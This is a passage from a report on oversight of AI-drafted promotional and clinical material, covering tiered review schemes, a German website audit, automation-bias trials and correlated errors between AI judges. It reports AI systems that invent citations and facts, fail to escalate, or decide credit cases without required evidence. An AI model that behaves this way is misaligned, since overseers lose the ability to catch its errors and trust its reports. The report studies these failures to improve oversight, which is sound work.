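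Kang estimates that firms would keep 84% to 97% of the speed of unsupervised AI coding, with a central estimate of 91%. Every input is an assumption. The central estimate assumes that 70% of tasks are internal and run at 98% of full speed, 20% affect customers and run at 85%, and 10% are in the top tier and run at 55%. Kang acknowledges that "no production deployment data is available", and a planned review by five to eight practitioners has not yet taken place.

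Most of the saving comes from the internal tasks, but a drug company's promotional emails all go to customers. If the bottom tier were empty and the other two kept their two-to-one ratio, the same assumptions would give 75%, and a person would also have to approve every email. Kang's scheme therefore comes close to full review for promotion, except that the person who approves an email doesn't have to be a specialist.

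The published rules also contain a mistake. Kang intends uncertain cases to move up a tier, but the procedure assigns customer-facing tasks to the middle tier before it checks how certain the classification is. As a result, an internal task with an uncertain classification goes to the top tier, while an equally uncertain customer-facing task stays in the middle. This contradicts Kang's claim that raising a task's risk never reduces its oversight. Moving the uncertainty check to the start would fix the mistake.

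A company should also be wary of Kang's rule for relaxing oversight. Under this rule, a type of task may move to a lighter tier after 20 clean releases in a row if it meets other conditions, including approval from compliance staff. A run that short is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

### What staff want from AI checks

Veeva's *AI in MLR* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people who create, coordinate or review promotional content at ten drug companies. Of the 65 who answered a question about what they most often spend time correcting, 82% chose unsupported claims or missing references. Respondents wanted AI to check claims, references, spelling, logos, safety information and expired material before submission. None of the 11 categories of requests involved deciding whether a specialist should see the draft.

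About half of respondents (48%) had concerns about using AI in the approval process, including its accuracy and the need to ensure human oversight. The 52 people who answered a question about 2028 expected AI to drive 38% of the review process that year. Members of a Veeva focus group surveyed their own colleagues, and the results page also advertises Veeva's checking software. The survey is reasonable evidence of what some staff would like, but it can't show whether the checks work.

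### The German website audit

The largest published example of AI screening in this field comes from German health insurance. In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, the consultant Martin Möller describes filtering 56,198 pages from 84 websites in stages. Fixed rules checked for signs of possible problems, and a cheap language model helped identify 37,983 pages as lower priority. A model then reviewed the other 18,215 in more detail, recording statements that might need a medical, legal or editorial check and quoting the relevant passages.

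This produced 35,998 records. Software then searched each page for the quoted words and found them in 31,347 cases. That check can catch a quotation the model made up, but it can't show whether the quoted statement is true. The system queued 21,452 records for people to assess.

About 80% of the records about legal framing and 73% of those about medical content went into the queue, compared with only 18% of those about typical AI failings. Möller deliberately separated signs that AI had written a page from signs that the page might be wrong.

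The published results report little human review. Möller requires a documented human decision before anyone makes a public claim about a page, but doesn't state how many records a specialist confirmed or rejected. An internal follow-up on eight cases used another model, Claude Opus 4.6, which kept five, classified two as borderline and rejected one. The figure of 21,452 records measures workload, and nobody knows how many of them contain an error.

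### Limiting the flow

Naito's proposal is for institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Review is meaningful only if reviewers have enough hours to give each submission the time it needs. If the work grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Naito therefore wants to slow the growth of the work.

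The institution would limit how many items each verified person may submit and cap reviewers' hours. It would also score each item on features a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references. In the simplest version, an item with twice the usual number of both claims and references scores four. High-scoring items would face an extra hurdle. To show that such a hurdle is possible, Naito describes making submitters wait in an office for a number of hours proportional to the score, but doesn't recommend it.

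There are no data on how this would work. In Naito's simulations, combining the score with limits on submissions delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers. In most runs, this advantage disappeared if submitters learned to evade the score within about six years, though the limits held up better than the score.

Unlike a patent office, a drug company decides how much it writes. Naito excludes such settings, where adding reviewers may be enough. The company could still adopt the cap. If it gave marketers 50 hours of medical review a week to use as they chose, they would have a reason to ask for five variants instead of forty. Counting claims would work better than counting emails, because a limit on emails would encourage marketers to put more claims in each one.

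However, a cap doesn't separate true claims from false ones. An email containing the word "fast" counts the same towards the cap as one without it, so somebody still has to read every email. The cap is best understood as a way to make full review practical.

### Does the volume outrun the specialists?

In open systems, AI sometimes clearly increases the amount of material to review. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites research which found that patent examiners with less time for each application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

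The evidence is weaker for organisations that write their own material. Approval times at drug companies held steady in 2023 while the amount of content grew. Möller writes that the German websites contain more than specialists can continuously review, but doesn't measure this. An average website in the audit has about 670 pages. At 30 minutes a page, a specialist would need about 335 hours to read them all, or roughly two months of full-time work. The software's queue averages about 255 records per website, which would take about 128 hours at the same rate. An insurer would have to repeat the work as law and medicine changed, and some websites are far larger than average. Still, assigning a specialist to two months of work is an ordinary staffing decision, so an insurer that calls full review impossible may be unwilling to pay for it.

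A drug company that produces forty variants of every email could have too many for specialists to review. But the company chooses to produce that many, so it can't claim the volume forces it to review less.

### Are the misses random?

A screener's overall catch rate is misleading if its misses are concentrated among the hard cases. In an invented example, 100 drafts each contain a serious error. The error is plain in 90 of them, such as an added word or a wrong dose, and only implied in the other 10, like the stopwatch picture. A screener that catches 95% of the plain errors and 20% of the implied ones catches 87.5% overall. It misses 12.5 errors on average, and 8 of those are implied, although implied errors are only a tenth of the total.

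The German audit provides some evidence of this pattern. Möller had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reread 300 pages that the system had treated as lower priority. Möller chose more of these pages from groups that seemed likely to contain problems.

| Group of lower-priority pages | Pages reread | Possible need for review | Strong candidate for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, few warning signs | 30 | 1 | 0 |
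| Style or quality near the threshold | 45 | 9 | 5 |
| Benefits or legal content | 75 | 23 | 9 |
| Medical or legal, many warning signs | 90 | 18 | 13 |
| Medical context | 60 | 7 | 15 |

Gemini found a possible need for review on 100 of the 300 pages. That rate doesn't apply to all 37,983 lower-priority pages, because the sample leaned towards risky ones. The differences between groups are more informative. Gemini rated one in four of the medical-context pages as a strong candidate for review, and none of the general ones. No person checked these ratings, and Gemini may flag medical text more readily. But if it was roughly right, the screener passed over pages that needed review in the field where a specialist is most useful.

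Tests of AI advice to patients support the same conclusion. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, under 16 different conditions. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing somebody within a day or two.

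Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory cases and in 3 of the other 100 responses. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 also made this error more often in high-risk cases. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a model can hardly understate the urgency of a case that isn't urgent. Choosing care for a patient is also a different task from checking an email, so the tests are mainly a reason to ask a software vendor what share of each type of error its product catches.

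For now, it would be safer to let the software add items to the specialist's queue than to let it remove any. A physician should review every draft that the manager's rule selects, whatever score the software gives it, as well as any other draft the software flags. This arrangement gives up most of the time that screening could save, but a company could relax it for types of error that the software has proved able to catch.

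### Would the same draft get the same answer twice?

Möller also compared how Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro judged 182 flagged cases. The models agreed on 75.8% of them. Claude would have sent 87 cases on for further review or a check against sources, but DeepSeek gave 27 of those a low priority. An insurer that switched from Claude to DeepSeek would therefore lose almost a third of these cases from its queue, even though nobody had changed the rule.

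A single model can also be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant.

These figures probably overstate the problem for text. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The figures may be more relevant to pictures in emails, though one task was counting coffee mugs without steam, which is a different skill from realising that a stopwatch implies speed.

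If a screener judged each variant correctly 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would judge all forty correctly only about 30% of the time (0.97⁴⁰). When several variants share a claim, such as "fast", and the screener flags it in even one of them, the company should hold every variant that contains it. This won't help if the screener misreads the claim every time.

### Do the drafting and screening models share blind spots?

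Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and on one benchmark each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). A second model would therefore catch about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with the 92% a company might expect if it assumed the errors were independent.

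Smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared few errors with the leading models, so combining both kinds gave more independent evidence. This was of limited use because the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time and often disagreed with the leading models because they were wrong. On that benchmark, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. On a second benchmark, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did slightly better.

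In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied a set-up closer to screening. They compared cheap classifiers, which give a probability for each permitted answer, with ordinary language models on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. When a classifier called Jev was highly confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated the effect of having a language model recheck only the classifier's uncertain verdicts. This mainly saved money, and even with the best possible thresholds it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

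Some of these errors may have been differences in convention, since most of the AI judges marked more harshly than the human raters did. A physician in the second stage might also do better than another model by being right where both models are wrong. But the physician would see only the verdicts that the classifier was unsure about, so its confident errors would go out without review.

Neither study was designed to test how well a model checks drafts by a related model, though a drug company would probably use that pairing. Related models may share errors, which the checker would then miss. In Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues' experiment on present-tense claims, two AI models read the claims more broadly than people did. A screener that does the same might not flag "lowers blood pressure in patients with hypertension". Möller describes a similar problem when a page and the model reviewing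 it both rely on a law that has since changed. The audit addressed this by prompting a check against sources wherever certain recent legal and medical changes might apply.

A company can do something similar by giving the software something definite to compare the email against. Asking a model whether an email includes each of the four approved facts leaves less room for it to repeat the drafting model's assumptions than asking whether the email is misleading. Buying the screener from a different supplier is worthwhile if it costs little, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different suppliers shared about as many errors as models from the same one.

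### A trial of graded against full review

In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, software rated each mammogram's risk to determine how many radiologists would read it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's help. Under standard practice, two radiologists read every scan.

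The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to graded or standard reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that graded reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced reading work by 44.2%. An earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, found no sign that detection was falling.

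The researchers also followed up women whose scans had seemed clear, which was the only way to learn what the graded system had missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer cancers between screening rounds in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence for moving the second reader to the riskier scans, but because a radiologist read every scan, even the safest, it didn't test leaving any unread.

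A drug company could randomly assign campaigns to full or graded medical review. It should assign whole campaigns, because variants of one email share their errors. In the UK, a doctor or pharmacist would still certify everything in both groups, so the experiment would compare only the review before certification. Afterwards, a panel of specialists would check a random sample of the released material against the clinical trial reports, without knowing which group each item came from. The sample must include items that no specialist had seen. The company should decide in advance how many extra errors it would tolerate in return for the time saved, and count implied claims and omissions separately.

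The result would depend heavily on how well specialists work when they have to read everything. In the earlier example of 1,000 items a week, they caught 60% of the errors in the items they read. If that rate fell below about 41% when they read all 1,000 items instead of the riskiest 100, full review would catch fewer errors than graded review. So the company can't compare the two methods just by having specialists read everything and noting what the software would have skipped. That would measure how many errors the software misses, but not whether specialists read better when they have less to read.

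The main obstacle to a trial is its size. In the same example, full review releases 1.12 errors per 1,000 items and graded review releases 1.66. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the panel would have to check about 75,000 items from each group, which the company would need almost three years to produce. The trial could be far smaller if known errors were planted in drafts and removed before release. Around 100 planted errors in each group would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 41%. They would need to include pictures like the stopwatch and omissions like the missing placebo group, in realistic proportions, because a trial that planted only wrong doses and the word "fast" would make the software look better than it is.

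## Do specialists catch the errors that are sent to them?

Specialists often miss errors in AI output, including errors they know enough to recognise. Nobody appears to have published a properly described experiment on medical reviewers of promotional material. Most of the evidence comes from doctors making diagnoses with AI advice, and some comes from doctors checking AI-written messages and notes.

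### Trained doctors and wrong advice

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of automation bias. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received sound advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases, choosing errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

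*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these averages cover all six cases, and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points. Some physicians may not have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

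The trial had no group working without AI. Sound advice probably raised some scores, so part of the gap may come from help that the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors. The trial also had no untrained group. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the training did not prevent the effect, but the trial can't show whether the training reduced it.

Qazi and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice each physician received contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging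 assessments from three language models from different families.

The warnings raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and a gain at the low end would hardly justify the effort. Everyone in the second group saw both kinds of warning, so the trial can't show which kind worked. It also had no group that received sound advice throughout, so it doesn't show how much the bad advice still lowered scores despite the warnings.

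The traffic light works only if the other models detect that the advice is wrong. They may detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors a leading model made itself, because leading models share many of their errors. A green light beside "lowers blood pressure in patients with hypertension" could make a medical reviewer less careful than having no light.

### An older finding about radiologists

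Doctors followed wrong advice from computers before they had chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

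| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The sizes of these drops can't be applied to a clinic, because a working system makes far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and no patient's treatment depended on these readings.

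Human advice can also mislead specialists. In another experiment covered by the same review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A regulatory reviewer who sees the medical reviewer's approval on the blood-pressure email may therefore be influenced by it, much as a radiologist can be influenced by a suggested rating.

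Doctors can also ignore good advice. In a trial with 50 physicians and six complex cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. A company can't assume that a competent reviewer working with a competent model will do at least as well as the better of the two alone.

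### Errors in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to reviewing an AI draft. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One draft had a mistake in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

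PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. That would make d, the share of errors a specialist catches, about one-third here, compared with the 60% assumed in the earlier threshold example. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

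Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A company can therefore infer from frequent edits that reviewers read the AI drafts, but not that they checked the medical content.

This was a small simulation in one part of the United States, and it had no comparison with replies that physicians wrote themselves, which would also have contained some mistakes. But the task was ordinary, and a rule that sent these messages to "a doctor" would have sent them to qualified physicians like these.

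Review can work much better. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A likely explanation is that doctors checking their own dictation remember what they said and can easily compare the note with it. The medical reviewer of the blood-pressure email probably did not run the trial, and has to open a report to make a similar comparison.

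### Why missing information is harder to spot

As at Purolea, a reviewer can notice an omission only if they already know what the text should contain. O'Kane and colleagues give a similar reason why omissions may be particularly hard to spot in clinical notes.

Omissions are also common. O'Kane and colleagues report that about 1.5% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained something invented, while the notes left out clinically relevant content from about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcript. Of the inventions, 44% could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Multiplying these figures gives serious inventions in roughly 0.65% of note sentences and serious omissions in roughly 0.58% of transcript sentences. A transcript normally has more sentences than its note, so a typical consultation probably produced at least as many serious omissions as serious inventions.

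Better models still invent and omit details. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro by Grolleau and colleagues, in which 2 of 100 clinical summaries contained an invention and 25 contained an omission. Only one summary was judged likely to cause at least moderate harm, so most of the omissions may not have mattered much.

Some omissions in AI drafts are good editing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented detail. When six physicians wrote notes on the same six cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI. The invented detail was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This is only one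 example, but it suggests that a physician who knows what happened to the patient will usually notice a procedure that was never performed.

The evidence that reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements is weaker than the argument for it. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, most physicians missed the wrong medicine name too, even though that error was plainly visible.

#### The Takeda study

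*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) studied documents much closer to the drug company's work. To test a new medicine in people in the United States, a company must first send the FDA an application with summaries of its laboratory and animal studies. The researchers, from Takeda and the software firm Weave, had Weave's tool redraft these summaries for two old Takeda applications. For one application, the tool drafted summaries of 61 reports, totalling 18,870 pages, in 3.7 hours. Takeda's writers estimated the same work took about 100 hours by hand.

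An experienced regulatory writer then scored the drafts. Correctness was above 89% of the maximum in every section, but completeness in the toxicology sections, which cover harmful effects, was 32% for one application and 59% for the other. A reviewer who checked only whether each sentence in the weaker toxicology summary was true would have found few errors, although the summary lacked much of what the FDA needs. The drafts were three to five times as long as expert-written ones, which makes omissions harder to notice.

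The tool left out the required analysis that confirms whether the animals received the intended dose every time. Eser and colleagues had defined a critical error as one likely to change how a regulator interprets the medicine's safety, effectiveness or compliance, and they gave the omission of this analysis as an example. They still reported that the drafts contained no critical errors, which is hard to accept under their own definition.

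One assessor scored the drafts, Weave's staff co-wrote the paper, and the tool used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. The study is therefore weak evidence of how complete such drafts would be today. It is more useful as an example of how to find omissions. The assessor scored completeness separately, against what regulators require, and so had a reason to look for an analysis that the draft never mentioned.

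Companies can build such a list from experience with their own tools. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that note-writing software most often left out the patient's social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms the patient had described, and recommended that clinicians concentrate on these. The drug company could extend its list of approved facts in the same way.

#### When the software raises no alarm

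A missing warning can mislead a reviewer just as missing text can. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is still a reason for caution about sending the medical reviewer an email with "fast" highlighted. The reviewer will probably deal with "fast" and may look less closely at the rest of the email.

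### Citations that nobody looked up

The clearest examples of purely nominal review come from lawyers. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared. The order relied on two court decisions that did not exist. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and in 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside. The lawyer's appeal brief had cited more nonexistent cases, and the court imposed a $2,500 penalty. The appeal judges suspected that AI had produced the citations but did not establish it.

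An invented case is among the easiest errors to catch. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for the name and see that nothing comes up, even without understanding divorce law. The lawyer and the trial judge were both qualified to review the order, and both signed it. A third lawyer would have helped only by looking up the cases. The other side, which had a strong reason to look, found the problem.

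Scientific peer reviewers have let similar errors through. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two large computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. Reviewers may reasonably spend their time on the methods and results, and perhaps nobody had told them to check references.

### From diagnosis to promotional text

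MLR review should be easier than the task in the diagnosis experiments. The medical reviewer can check the email against an approved sentence and a trial report, whereas a doctor with a difficult case may have no reliable answer to compare the advice with. If the marketing manager has escalated the email properly, it also comes with a question for the reviewer, whereas nobody told the doctors in the experiments where to look. A UK signatory is professionally accountable for the certificate, while a participant in a simulation risks only a low score.

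Other differences suggest the opposite. Half the cases in both trials by Qazi and colleagues contained errors, as did more than a fifth of the drafts in the message experiment. In the invented example of 1,000 items a week, even the doubtful group had errors in only one item in a hundred. Naito argues, citing earlier research, that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. Biro and colleagues suspected that this had already happened in their experiment, where most of the drafts were fine.

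Time is another problem. The physicians in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. At that rate, reviewing forty variants of one email would take more than eight hours, and few companies would give a medical reviewer a full day to do it.

So the diagnosis results are good evidence that expertise and AI training don't guarantee careful checking, but a poor guide to how many promotional errors a particular team will catch. The message experiment is a better guide because its participants edited text, but they too had no approved version to compare with the draft. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which used a more lifelike setting, reports a possible sign of over-reliance when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but the result was inconclusive.

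### Remedies and the evidence for them

If the medical reviewer reads the trial report before the draft and notes that the investigators first measured blood pressure at week four, the word "fast" in the draft will contradict that note. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports the closest experiment, and its results are discouraging. In it, 48 physicians worked with an AI system whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Half of them made their own assessment before they saw the AI's. Their unaided performance held steady, but their performance after seeing the advice still fell as the AI got worse.

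Only three physicians in each group of 24 reported noticing the decline without being asked. When asked directly, 8 of those who had judged first and 10 of those who had seen the AI's output first said they had noticed. Forming an opinion first evidently doesn't help much if the doctor then abandons it. Specialists may find it harder to abandon a written fact from a trial report than an opinion about an uncertain diagnosis, but nobody seems to have tested that.

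Linking each claim to the exact page of its source makes it easier to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* hypothesises that AI helps radiologists more than it helps doctors with open-ended diagnosis because a radiologist can inspect a marked spot quickly, while checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. If so, a link that opens a trial report at the right table should help reviewers too. The link doesn't help if the reviewer treats its existence as proof of the claim, as readers may already do with genuine references.

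Ordinary links also don't help a reviewer find omissions, because a missing claim has no link. The reviewer would still need the list of approved facts.

Having the AI explain itself is a weaker substitute. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. But when GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same answer as GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases if they saw its reasoning and 30.6% if they saw only its diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have helped mostly in ways other than helping radiologists catch errors, partly because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step.

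Radiologists did worst with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the top answer and its explanation were both wrong, they matched that answer 80% of the time. These percentages rest on only a few cases, since GPT-4 got between four and seven of the 20 wrong depending on the format, and the cases it got wrong varied between formats. The result is still a warning for MLR committees about software that offers three alternative wordings for a claim, because choosing the best of the three may feel like reviewing even if the clinical trial supports none of them.

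If each reader catches one-third of errors, as in the message experiment, and their misses are independent, two readers would catch 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%, and three would catch about 70%. Real readers will catch fewer, because doctors often overlook the same errors. They will do worse still if the second reader sees the first one's approval, as the Georgia judge in effect did, so the company should hide the first decision until the second is complete. It may also catch more errors by giving the two readers different tasks, with one checking each claim against the report and the other looking for missing facts.

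If rare errors make reviewers careless, a company could make errors more common by planting drafts with known faults and telling the reviewer afterwards. Airport security does something similar, using software that adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of bags. The experiments on doctors used planted errors to measure performance, but did not test whether planting them regularly improves it. In a drug company, a planted draft that the reviewer misses could be sent to doctors, so somebody other than the reviewer has to keep a list of the planted drafts and block their release.

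Regular tests might also keep skills from fading. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so other changes could explain the fall. If AI caused the fall, medical reviewers who always work with highlighted drafts may also get worse at reading plain ones.

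**Limits on workload.** Naito's case for capping what reviewers receive is mainly theoretical, though evidence that rushed patent examiners search less gives it some support. The Takeda figures show why the limit can't be based on how fast AI writes. A writer who spent 100 hours on the summaries would have learned a good deal about the 61 reports, but a reviewer who receives the finished draft after 3.7 hours has yet to learn anything about them. If the company books only an afternoon for the review, nobody will have time to read the sources.

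### Writing the specialist's task into the rule

The evidence for any single remedy is modest, and the traffic-light trial is the only randomised test here in which a warning raised doctors' scores. There is stronger evidence that a qualified person's approval can be nearly worthless. A rule that a physician must approve the email doesn't require that physician to open the trial report. All the physicians who sent the faulty messages in the experiment by Biro and colleagues would have complied with such a rule.

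The rule for the blood-pressure email already requires the medical reviewer to find the relevant result and note the page. The experiments suggest a fuller instruction, in this order:

1. Before opening the draft, write down from the trial report who took part, how long the trial lasted, the size of the effect, the comparison, and when the investigators first measured blood pressure.
2. Mark where each of these facts appears in the draft, and restore any that is missing or explain why the email doesn't need it.
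3. For every other claim about the medicine, note the page that supports it. If there is none, delete the claim.
4. Only then look at the manager's question and any passages that software has highlighted.

Most companies will find the last step the oddest, since the manager's question is the reason the email was escalated. The step is meant to keep the word "fast" from taking up all the reviewer's attention, as the AI's prompts may have done with the breast-screening readers. It is a guess based on one small study, and a company could reasonably drop it if reviewers find it wastes their time.

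A full check like this takes longer than answering one question. The rule should state which of the two the company wants, because a medical reviewer who has answered "No, the trial doesn't support 'fast'" has not approved the rest of the email. If the approval system has only one button, marketing will probably treat the answer as approval of everything. The company should also tell the UK signatory which parts of the medical reviewer's work to look up again. If the reviewer has recorded the pages, the signatory may be entitled to rely on some of that work, but without a clear instruction each may assume that the other has opened the report.

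The added time may be worthwhile. If a careful review takes twice as long as a quick one and catches twice as many errors, the threshold for escalation stays the same and half as many reviews are wasted for each error caught.

Sokol, a writer on professional ethics cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, recommends that clinicians be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation other than that the system produced it, and that they write the reason down. The record of pages and findings that the rule already requires fits this advice.

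Finally, the rule has to cover a specialist who has forty drafts to review in two hours and no access to the trial report. Most people in that position will sign off on the drafts unless the rule allows them to return drafts unreviewed and bars marketing from treating a returned draft as approved.

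## How can an organisation tell whether its rules work?

Suppose that three months after the drug company adopts its escalation rule, the head of compliance reports that marketing sent 10% of AI drafts to the medical reviewer. This figure indicates the reviewer's workload, but not whether marketing sent the right drafts. If 30 of 1,000 drafts contained a claim that a physician needed to check, the 100 escalated drafts could include all 30 or none.

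*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives an example of a misleading escalation rate. An AI agent investigated 60 possible frauds. The main escalation rule passed a case to a person if the agent disagreed with a separate classifier whose score was clearly high or clearly low. Only two cases (3.3%) were escalated, and the agent had been wrong about both. It had also been wrong about 19 of the other 58, so 19 of its 21 errors never reached a person, even though the low escalation rate and lack of wasted reviews made the process look efficient. The researchers wrote the rule after seeing where the agent failed, and used an artificially balanced sample, so the percentages don't predict how the rule would work in a bank.

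The researchers could count those 19 errors because they knew the right answers. A company usually doesn't know them, so it learns about missed escalations only if somebody complains or checks the drafts that nobody escalated.

Software can find some missed escalations afterwards if the trigger is mechanical. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) reports a benchmark of 23,000 credit cases in which the software deciding them was supposed to escalate whenever a necessary source of evidence had not responded. This happened in 3,582 cases, and a basic version of the software decided 55.1% of them anyway. Adding a checking layer reduced that share to 6.5%. The drug company could similarly search for emails that lack one of the four approved facts and have no decision from the medical reviewer.

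That search would find drafts that the manager should have escalated under the rule. It would not find the stopwatch picture, because the manager followed the original rule correctly and its trigger didn't cover pictures. The company should count the two kinds of failure separately, since training might help a manager who overlooks a trigger but can't fix a gap in the trigger itself.

### What to measure

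| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Items that needed a specialist and did not reach one, as a share of all items that needed one | The person checking may overlook the same errors |
| False escalations | Items sent to a specialist who was not needed, as a share of all escalated items | A claim that turns out to be true may still have needed checking |
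| Share changed | Escalated drafts whose substance the specialist changed, as a share of all escalated drafts | Few changes may mean good drafts or careless reading |
| Time to decision | Time from escalation to the specialist's answer, with reading time recorded separately | A faster review may be a worse one |
| Agreement | Share of drafts on which two reviewers independently give the same answer | Both may be wrong |

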